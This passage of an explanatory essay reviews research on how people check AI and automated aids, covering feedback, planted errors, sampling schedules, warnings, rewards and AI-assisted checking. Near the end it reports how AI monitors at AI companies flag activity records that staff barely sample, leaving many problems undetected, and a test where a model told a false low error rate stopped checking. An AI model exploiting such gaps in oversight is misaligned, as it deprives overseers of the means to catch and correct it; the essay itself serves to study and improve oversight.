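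Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Some participants never changed their estimate within any task, although they saw results just as surprising as the others did. Their estimates stayed an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points at the start of a task to 21.1 at the end.

Unchanged estimates also affect how researchers should interpret an average update. Across all reports, people updated by about half the benchmark amount. Among the reports that changed, the figure was about 95%, though excluding unchanged reports necessarily raises it. Suppose that ten users should each raise their estimate by six points. If all ten raise it by three, the average increase is half of what it should be. If five raise it by six and five do nothing, the average is the same, but a designer has to reach five people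 who have not responded at all.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways feedback can fail: the person's reported belief doesn't change, it changes too little, or it changes but the person relies on the aid as before. They did not measure how common each failure is. They offer more evidence on the first than on the other two, and they did not model how changes in belief affect reliance. The bread shop looks like an example of the third failure, since the totals raised trust but hardly changed what people ordered.

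The remedies would differ too. Biswas and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a summary of many results might change a belief that single results don't. A user who already has an accurate belief but doesn't act on it needs something else, such as advice on which outputs to check.

### How an overall figure can mislead

A display may also change people's beliefs and still lead them to check the wrong outputs. Suppose that the analyst's assistant is right 98% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on figures from scanned documents, which make up 2% of her work. In 1,000 outputs, she can expect the following:

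| Source of the figure | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Everything else | 980 | 14 | 1.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A display that reads "98% accurate" might persuade her to check nothing. If she instead compares the 2% error rate with her break-even rate of 1.7%, she will check everything, spending 50 hours to save 60. But if she checks only the figures from scanned documents, she will spend one hour and save 18. The overall accuracy rate would lead her either to miss the worst errors or to spend another 49 hours on checks that save only 42.

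A breakdown by type of case needs more data, because the record contains few examples of rare cases. The assistant gave 14 right answers out of 20 on scanned documents, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The uncertainty hardly matters in this example, because even at 88% she should check every scanned document.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared overall and case-by-case figures in an experiment with 272 people, who judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI's suggestions were right in 32 of 40 cases. Telling people that it was right 80% of the time raised their odds of following it by about a third, both when it was right and when it was wrong, although the increase for wrong suggestions was less certain. These people scored 79.6%, close to the 80% they would have scored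 by always following the AI.

Another group also saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people, and a further group instead saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion. These groups scored 81.5% and 82.5%, compared with 78.0% for a separately recruited group that worked without the AI. Both groups that saw a figure were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when the figure was low. But the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a high figure, and on those mistakes both groups followed the AI more often than people who saw no figure.

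The accuracy figures for similar people came from a second model, which correctly predicted whether the AI was right only 66% of the time. A detailed display may therefore need checking itself, and a user is even less likely to notice its errors than the aid's.

Running totals also react slowly when the aid changes. Suppose the assistant made 20 errors in its first 2,000 outputs, a rate of 1%, and an update then raises the rate to 5%. After another 200 outputs it will have made about ten more errors, but the total will still show only 1.4%. The total won't reach the break-even rate until about 400 outputs after the update, 20 of them wrong. A display of the last 200 outputs would show the change much sooner, but it would also give more false alarms. Even if the assistant stayed at 1%, that display would show 2% or higher about 14% of the time.

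### Explaining why the aid makes mistakes

Users who know why an aid fails may be able to judge whether a particular error means more are likely. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance did not justify it.

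This makes sense, because users who know why an aid makes errors still don't know how often it makes them. An aid that can mistake shadows for people might be wrong 2% or 40% of the time. The explanation may keep people from abandoning a good aid after one odd mistake, but it can equally lead them to excuse a bad one. An explanation is more useful if it identifies cases that the user can recognise in advance. If the analyst were warned that the assistant often misreads scanned documents, she would know where to spend her one hour.

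Explaining how the aid works can have the opposite effect. In the bread shop, people given no explanation followed the AI in 45% of rounds, compared with 40% for those who saw its calculations step by step and 36% for those who also read the reasoning behind them. Only the 36% figure was clearly different from 45%. Altintas and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that seeing the calculation made some of them think they could do better themselves. They were usually wrong, so the explanation made them rely on the AI too little.

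### Letting people see failures in training

People can also learn about an aid's mistakes by experiencing some during training, where a missed error does no damage. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm and diagnosed the fault. Operators could check each diagnosis by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and other readings one at a time.

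In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 23 participants that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to sound the alarm for two of the ten faults during training. In the later test, this group looked at more readings while the aid was reporting no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of this group also missed the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

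When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 18% of the first group and 22% of the second overlooked it too. The second group had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the first group had from its training, but most of the second group had overlooked that earlier fault.

The training did not improve how people checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and when the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74% of participants followed it, split almost equally between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) had given people wrong diagnoses in training. Those people later verified diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at more readings between alarms. People who experience a failure seem to learn to check for that kind of failure. Lee and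 See recommend this specificity, but it means that training has to include every important way the aid can fail.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) separately measured how much people checked the same kind of aid and whether they followed its wrong advice. After a training run without failures, the aid gave half of the 88 participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

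| | Early failure | No early failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary readings opened, over 20 correct diagnoses | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Followed the final wrong diagnosis, both groups together | 4.5% | 20.4% |

People who saw the aid fail early checked it more throughout the two-hour session. Fewer of them followed wrong advice later, but this difference came almost entirely from people who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. Among those who had seen 20, the difference was one person. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and with so few errors the groups could differ by chance. Even so, the result gives little assurance that one early failure protects people for long.

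More checking can't help everyone, either. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Anyone counting clicks would have classed all five as careful, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they had looked at.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The spacecraft experiments are compatible with this, since a few people who had seen the aid fail still made an error by following it. The experiments also suggest that experiencing failures can make such errors less common, at least for a while, and that many still occur when people are only warned.

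### Telling people how their cases ended

After training, users may never learn how their cases turned out. A doctor in an emergency department may accept an AI's reading of a scan, send the patient to a specialist and never learn the final diagnosis. Although the feedback would still come late, her hospital could send her the diagnosis with the scan and the AI's original reading, so that she wouldn't have to remember them.

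Users' trust in an aid can depend heavily on which cases they get feedback on. Suppose that an AI reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a tumour. It flags 60 scans, including 18 of the 20 with tumours, and the hospital takes tissue samples only from the flagged patients. The doctor learns that the AI was right about 18 patients and wrong about 42. It was wrong in 70% of the cases she hears about, but it misread only 44 of the 1,000 scans. She might start to dismiss its warnings, although nearly one in three flagged patients has a tumour. She also doesn't learn about the two tumours it missed, so she could rely too much on its all-clears.

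The hospital could also follow up some of the 940 patients whom the AI had cleared. If it chose 100 at random, it would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two missed tumours, so it would need to keep doing this for a long time or combine results from many doctors.

The final diagnosis also has to be independent of the AI. If the specialist read the AI's conclusion first and was inclined to agree with it, the doctor will receive a diagnosis that seems to confirm the AI's answer but partly repeats it.

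### Planted errors

Airports use threat image projection to give screeners quick feedback on very rare targets. Software adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. A message then tells the screener that the item was artificial, whether or not she spotted it. The answer is certain and arrives within seconds, and any miss is clearly the screener's own error. The added images also make targets less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

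An employer could do the same with an AI assistant by altering a figure known to be correct before the analyst sees it. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, she learns that she finds about 80% of errors like those, but she doesn't learn how often the assistant makes them.

However, the planted errors and the real errors she finds can together be used to estimate how many real errors she missed, a method software engineers call *error seeding*. Suppose she also catches 16 real errors in the same 1,000 outputs. If she catches 80% of real errors too, there were about 20, and she missed four. The estimate is rough, because catching 16 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. To know the rate to within ten percentage points, she would need about 60 planted errors, which would take 150 working days at this pace. A team of ten would have enough in 15 days to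 judge the team as a whole.

Anthropic planted errors in a similar way when it slipped dangerous commands into permission prompts. But each tester saw only one, so the experiment can't show whether regularly planting errors would have kept testers alert. The spacecraft experiments come closer to testing this, since the researchers arranged the wrong diagnoses, and one early failure raised checking for the rest of the session. Still, a two-hour session is very different from a year of work in which people know to expect more planted errors.

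Planting errors involves some deception, which an employer can limit by telling users in advance that some outputs will contain planted errors. The employer should also reveal each planted error as soon as the user has dealt with it, or the aid will seem less accurate than it is. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the employer secretly spoils another 1% of its outputs, the user will see an error rate of 2% and wrongly conclude that checking everything is worthwhile. If the user misses a planted error, the system must withdraw it before it reaches a client.

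Plants also take time. If the analyst checks every output anyway, 20 plants add one hour per 1,000 outputs, a small amount of time for learning whether her checks work. More time is wasted when plants keep people doing checks that they would be right to give up. With an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, plants that encouraged her to check all 1,000 outputs would make her look more diligent but leave her 20 hours worse off. An employer should therefore find out how often the aid is wrong before using plants to maintain checking.

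People may also learn to spot the plants instead of real faults. Screeners could learn to recognise pictures that the software reuses, or the slightly unnatural way they sit in the bag. If the errors planted in the analyst's work are all altered digits, she may become very good at noticing those, while the assistant's real errors are correct numbers taken from the wrong year. She might then catch 16 of the 20 plants but only eight of the 20 real errors. The seeding calculation would give an estimate of two missed real errors, when she had missed 12.

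Bahner and colleagues' results support this worry, since people who had learned to watch for missed alarms were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. An employer could make the planted mistakes more realistic by copying ones the assistant has made. But it can copy only mistakes that somebody has caught, so it would never plant the ones that everyone overlooks.

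## Prompting, scheduling and rewarding checks

Performance displays and planted errors give users better evidence, but users still have to decide how much to check. Other designs influence checking directly. A schedule can specify which outputs to check, and a prompt can interrupt someone who is about to accept one. Employers can also reward accuracy or make each check quicker.

### A schedule that reacts to errors

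In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan for inspecting goods on a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction *f* of items. On finding a bad one, go back to step 1.

Suppose the analyst follows this plan with *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%. She checks everything until 50 outputs in a row are right, and after that software picks about one output in ten for her to check. As soon as she finds an error, she returns to checking everything. The plan determines how much she checks, regardless of her mood, her deadline or her opinion of the assistant.

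If each output is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and her checks catch every error, the share of outputs she checks in the long run is

*F* = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ].

At an error rate of 2%, full checking lasts for 87 outputs on average and random checking for 500. She checks all of the 87 and about 50 of the 500, or 23% of the total. At an error rate of 10%, full checking lasts for about 1,930 outputs because she rarely gets 50 clean ones in a row. Random checking lasts for only 100, so she checks 96% of the total.

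The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, assuming each check takes three minutes and each uncaught error wastes three hours. Time saved is relative to checking nothing.

| Error rate | Share checked | Errors missed | Time saved by the plan | Time saved by checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 8 | −3 hours | −20 hours |
| 2% | 23% | 15 | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 5% | 59% | 20 | 59 hours | 100 hours |
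| 10% | 96% | 4 | 239 hours | 250 hours |

Under the break-even rule, she would do better to check everything or nothing if she knew the error rate. The plan is useful because she doesn't know the rate. It wastes little time on a good assistant and gets most of the benefit of full checking with a very bad one. It also limits the errors that get through. She misses the most, about 22 per 1,000 outputs, when the error rate is steady at about 4%. At higher error rates, she checks so much more that fewer errors get through.

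At a 1% error rate, she loses three hours by checking at random, but the checks let her notice if the rate changes. If an update raises the rate to 5%, she will find the first error after 200 outputs on average, or ten working days.

### Where the schedule can fail

The limit of 22 missed errors assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, a condition that Derman, Johns and Lieberman call statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (1959). Hryniewicz gives a formula for the worst case without statistical control, which comes to 150 missed errors per 1,000 outputs with these settings. To reach that rate, the assistant would have to get 50 outputs right and then every output wrong until she caught an error. That would take ten outputs on average, so she would miss an average of nine errors in every 60 outputs. Hryniewicz cites a description of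 this pattern as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

A milder version could easily happen in an office. Suppose the analyst has reached random checking when 20 figures from scanned documents arrive together, and 30% of them are wrong. She has a 54% chance of finding none of the errors. A separate schedule for scanned documents would solve this, because at a 30% error rate she would almost never get 50 clean outputs in a row, so she would keep checking every scanned figure.

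Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection the plan's weakest point because it can make the workload fluctuate. With an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, each error found during random checking would lead to about 65 extra checks, or more than three hours of work. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed a version that returns to full inspection only if a second bad item is found soon after the first. A single isolated error then doesn't trigger full inspection, but the response to a real decline is slower, so they also proposed a version in which inspectors check the next four items immediately after a bad one.

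The schedule works much less well if her checks miss errors. If she catches only a fraction *d* of the errors she looks at, each check finds an error with probability *dp*, which replaces *p* in the formula. Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and she catches half of the errors she looks at. The effective error rate in the formula is then 5%, so she checks 59% of outputs instead of 96% and misses about 70 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of four.

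The schedule also gives people a reason to be careless. Someone who skims finds fewer errors, reaches 50 "clean" outputs sooner and then has less checking to do. An employer who used it would therefore need another way to test whether the checks worked, such as planting errors.

### Asking people to think first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people as they make a decision to make them think more carefully. For example, a system can ask for the user's own answer before showing the aid's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

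A later experiment had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then after seeing an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of extra support.

Answering first gave people limited protection against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 94 (46%) of the 203 answers they had got right on their own. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether people would have given up more correct answers without this step.

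Of the six kinds of support, showing the AI's confidence had the clearest benefit for accuracy. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the suggestion brought no clear improvement, and neither did asking for their feedback. Chen and colleagues suspect that these two designs demanded too much effort and made people too critical. But each design had only 18 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

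Forcing people to think may also help little if they lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Someone who doesn't know how many carbohydrates a meal contains can reflect for a long time without finding the AI's mistake, but might find it quickly by looking at the packet. A prompt to make a specific comparison may therefore help more than a general request to reconsider.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed those defects.

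### Telling people to be sceptical

Adding a warning takes much less work than redesigning an interface. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a warning at Paderborn University with 131 people across four small experiments. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, once alone and once with advice they believed came from an AI. In two of the experiments they judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and in the other two they sorted abstract shapes by rules they had tried to learn.

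The accuracy of the AI's advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. All participants were told that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. Half were also told that some errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The researchers measured performance by *d*′, which shows how well someone can tell two categories apart. A score of zero is no better than guessing. Participants averaged 0.95 alone and 1.83 with advice.

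| Change in *d*′ with advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical instruction made people benefit less from good advice and did not clearly protect them from bad advice. The overall difference in performance is tiny and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't improve performance than that it made performance worse. The evidence that people relied too little on good advice is somewhat stronger. The instruction helped in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, and the online version of the same task showed the reverse.

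People accepted 77% of the advice with the sceptical instruction and 78% without it, so the instruction hardly changed their behaviour. It also gave them nothing new to check the advice against, and they still had to judge the same image by eye.

Peters and Scharlau relate their result to the disclaimers on chatbots. The comparison is imperfect because chatbot users can often look up the answer, and a warning might remind them to do so. The participants couldn't look up the answer, so the experiment didn't test whether disclaimers increase checking.

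### Rewarding accuracy

People might check more carefully if they stood to lose something by making mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

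In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". One of these, with 843 people, reminded them of the payments before every question:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Requests for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | – |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | – |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 2% | 5.3 of 6 |
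| AI available, payment | 16% | 8% | 4.5 of 6 |

Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer somewhat more accurately, but those with AI still got about 76% of the questions wrong. People gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with AI lost an average of 36 cents over six questions, while those with the same payments but no AI lost about 3 cents.

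The small size of the payments may be part of the reason, but people also believed the advice. In another experiment, participants with AI and payments rated their confidence at 74 out of 100. Under this scheme, answering pays off whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so it made sense for them to answer at that level of confidence. Rewarding correct answers doesn't show people which answers are correct.

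The experiments did not record whether anyone verified the advice, so the extra correct answers may have come from memory, guesses or searches. The experiments also used an AI that was almost always wrong. With a good AI, asking for advice less often would usually have made people less accurate.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined rewards with feedback. They gave people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

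Participants could consult an assistant, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
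| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle with no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Unlike the sceptical instruction, this combination made people better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected more of the wrong advice and accepted slightly more of the right advice. One likely reason is that these puzzles are easy to check. Anyone who adds up the two prices can see that 10 cents is wrong, whereas someone who has forgotten the colour of a film costume can't work it out.

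Nobody received only the money or only the feedback, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. People working on the puzzle without an assistant also did much better when they received both, so the combination seems to have improved their reasoning generally. Even with both, people whose assistant was wrong scored well below the 64.2% achieved without an assistant.

### Making people accountable

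Accountability can work like a reward because people who must answer for a mistake have more to lose from it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as showing that people held accountable for accuracy rely less on automation and make fewer errors of commission.

This might matter at work because an uncaught error may lose the analyst's employer three hours but cause her only 18 minutes of trouble. Under the break-even rule, a three-minute check then benefits her only if the assistant's error rate is above 3/18, or about 17%, while her employer's threshold is still 1.7%. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, she gains by skipping checks that her employer would want her to make.

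Her employer could narrow this gap by holding her responsible for errors, but only if someone discovers them and traces them to her. If that happens for only one error in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth of the stated one. The employer could make the penalty ten times as severe, but then an unlucky person would suffer greatly for a mistake that usually goes unpunished. She might also check far too much, or stop using a good assistant.

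Rewarding people for the number of checks they make would avoid the problem of hidden errors but encourage them to check without looking carefully. Rewarding them for the share of planted errors they catch comes closer to rewarding careful checks, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

### Making each check cheaper

Faster checks help even if users' motives stay the same. Suppose the assistant links each figure to the line in the accounts it came from, cutting the time per check from three minutes to 30 seconds. The break-even error rate falls from 1.7% to about 0.3%. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, checking 1,000 outputs takes a little over eight hours with the links and 50 hours without them, and saves 30 hours either way.

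The link also has to lead to independent evidence, such as the company's accounts. Another AI's summary of those accounts may repeat the same mistake. Even a link to the right document can mislead the analyst if it takes her to a matching number in the column for the wrong year, because she sees the figure she expected and moves on.

A quick check that misses some errors can save more time than a slower check that catches them all. At an error rate of 5%, a perfect three-minute check saves a net six minutes per output. A 30-second check saves more than that if it catches at least 72% of the errors. At an error rate of 1%, the three-minute check takes more time than it saves, but the 30-second check still saves time if it catches at least 28% of the errors.

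### AI help that passes on AI errors

An AI can also help people evaluate an answer by suggesting alternatives or breaking the question into parts. Shi and colleagues, a group led by Sampura Research with researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested both approaches. In their study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a plan for an AI agent was dangerous, whether a model had been deceptive, and whether factual claims were true.

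In one form of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. For each question, the researchers used the most common of three people's answers.

| | People alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall, Sonnet's help | 62.5% | 61.7% |
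| Correct where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct overall, Gemini's help | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Correct where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed when people had Sonnet's help, but they did much worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet alone would get about 347 wrong. People would answer 127 of those correctly on their own, but only 71 with Sonnet's help. With help, they would also get about 48 more of the other questions right, but Sonnet already had those right. Anyone using people to catch Sonnet's mistakes would therefore lose 56 corrections and gain almost nothing.

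These figures don't directly measure how often people catch an error in an answer they are checking, because the unassisted group answered the questions without seeing an AI answer. The researchers also defined "wrong" using answers the model gave separately, which could differ from the suggestions people saw. The groups came from separate studies, and random assignment was not established, so differences between participants may explain part of the drop.

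Other findings also support the explanation that people followed the AI. Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first and the right one lower in its list. On deception questions, people who picked an answer from such a list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own.

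Both methods did work well on some tasks, raising accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when different groups of people should receive different treatment. Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions, but Sonnet could not search the web when helping with these, while the version used for comparison could.

Showing evidence without a conclusion may avoid some of this harm. Shi and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues (2026) found people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without its verdict. With this approach, the analyst would open the relevant page of the accounts and read the figure before seeing the assistant's answer. The assistant would still choose the page, so she would have to check that it was the right one.

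### Using another AI to check

A separate AI can search for errors without tiring. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper.

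Using several different checkers therefore seems worthwhile, as long as they don't raise too many false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If a checker flagged 300 of the analyst's 1,000 outputs to find 14 of 20 errors, she would spend 15 hours investigating and save 42, but a checker that flagged all 1,000 would not help her.

Two AIs may also make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. A person working alone was therefore a more independent check on either model than the other model was, though people were slightly less accurate.

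AI checkers can instead select cases for people to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reports that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so staff read at most about 0.0001% of all records.

Like the doctor who hears only about flagged patients, these staff don't learn what the monitor missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged records would help, but slowly at this scale. If staff read 50 a week for a year and found no problems, they could rule out only problem rates above about 0.12%. With at least 50 million records a week, there could still be more than 50,000 problems a week.

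*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of American food benefits to show the value of combining ordinary reviews with reviews of cases flagged by AI. When the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews.

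### When the aid expresses uncertainty

An assistant can also help users choose what to check by reporting how uncertain each output is. As with the scanned documents, the analyst can then concentrate on the riskiest outputs. If the overall error rate is 2%, and the assistant marks as uncertain 10% of its outputs, containing 60% of the errors, checking only those saves her a net 31 hours per 1,000 outputs. Checking everything saves her only ten.

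Current models' stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but it is far from perfect. In a study by Shi and colleagues, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. Someone who checked only low-confidence answers would therefore miss many confident mistakes. Checking a random sample of the high-confidence answers would show how common these mistakes were.

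Shi and colleagues also list wording that expresses uncertainty among the more successful ways to reduce over-reliance. But people who rely less on an aid don't necessarily check it more, so researchers would have to record whether people opened a source as well as whether they accepted the answer.

Understating the error rate could lead reviewers to check less and miss errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reviewed draft briefs, 30% of which contained an error, and could look up the figures in them. When told the true error rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no brief reached the client with a wrong figure. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. The model's instructions stated the costs of its choices, and the test doesn't show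 how people would react, but it does show that a sensible rule for checking can fail when the error rate it depends on is wrong.
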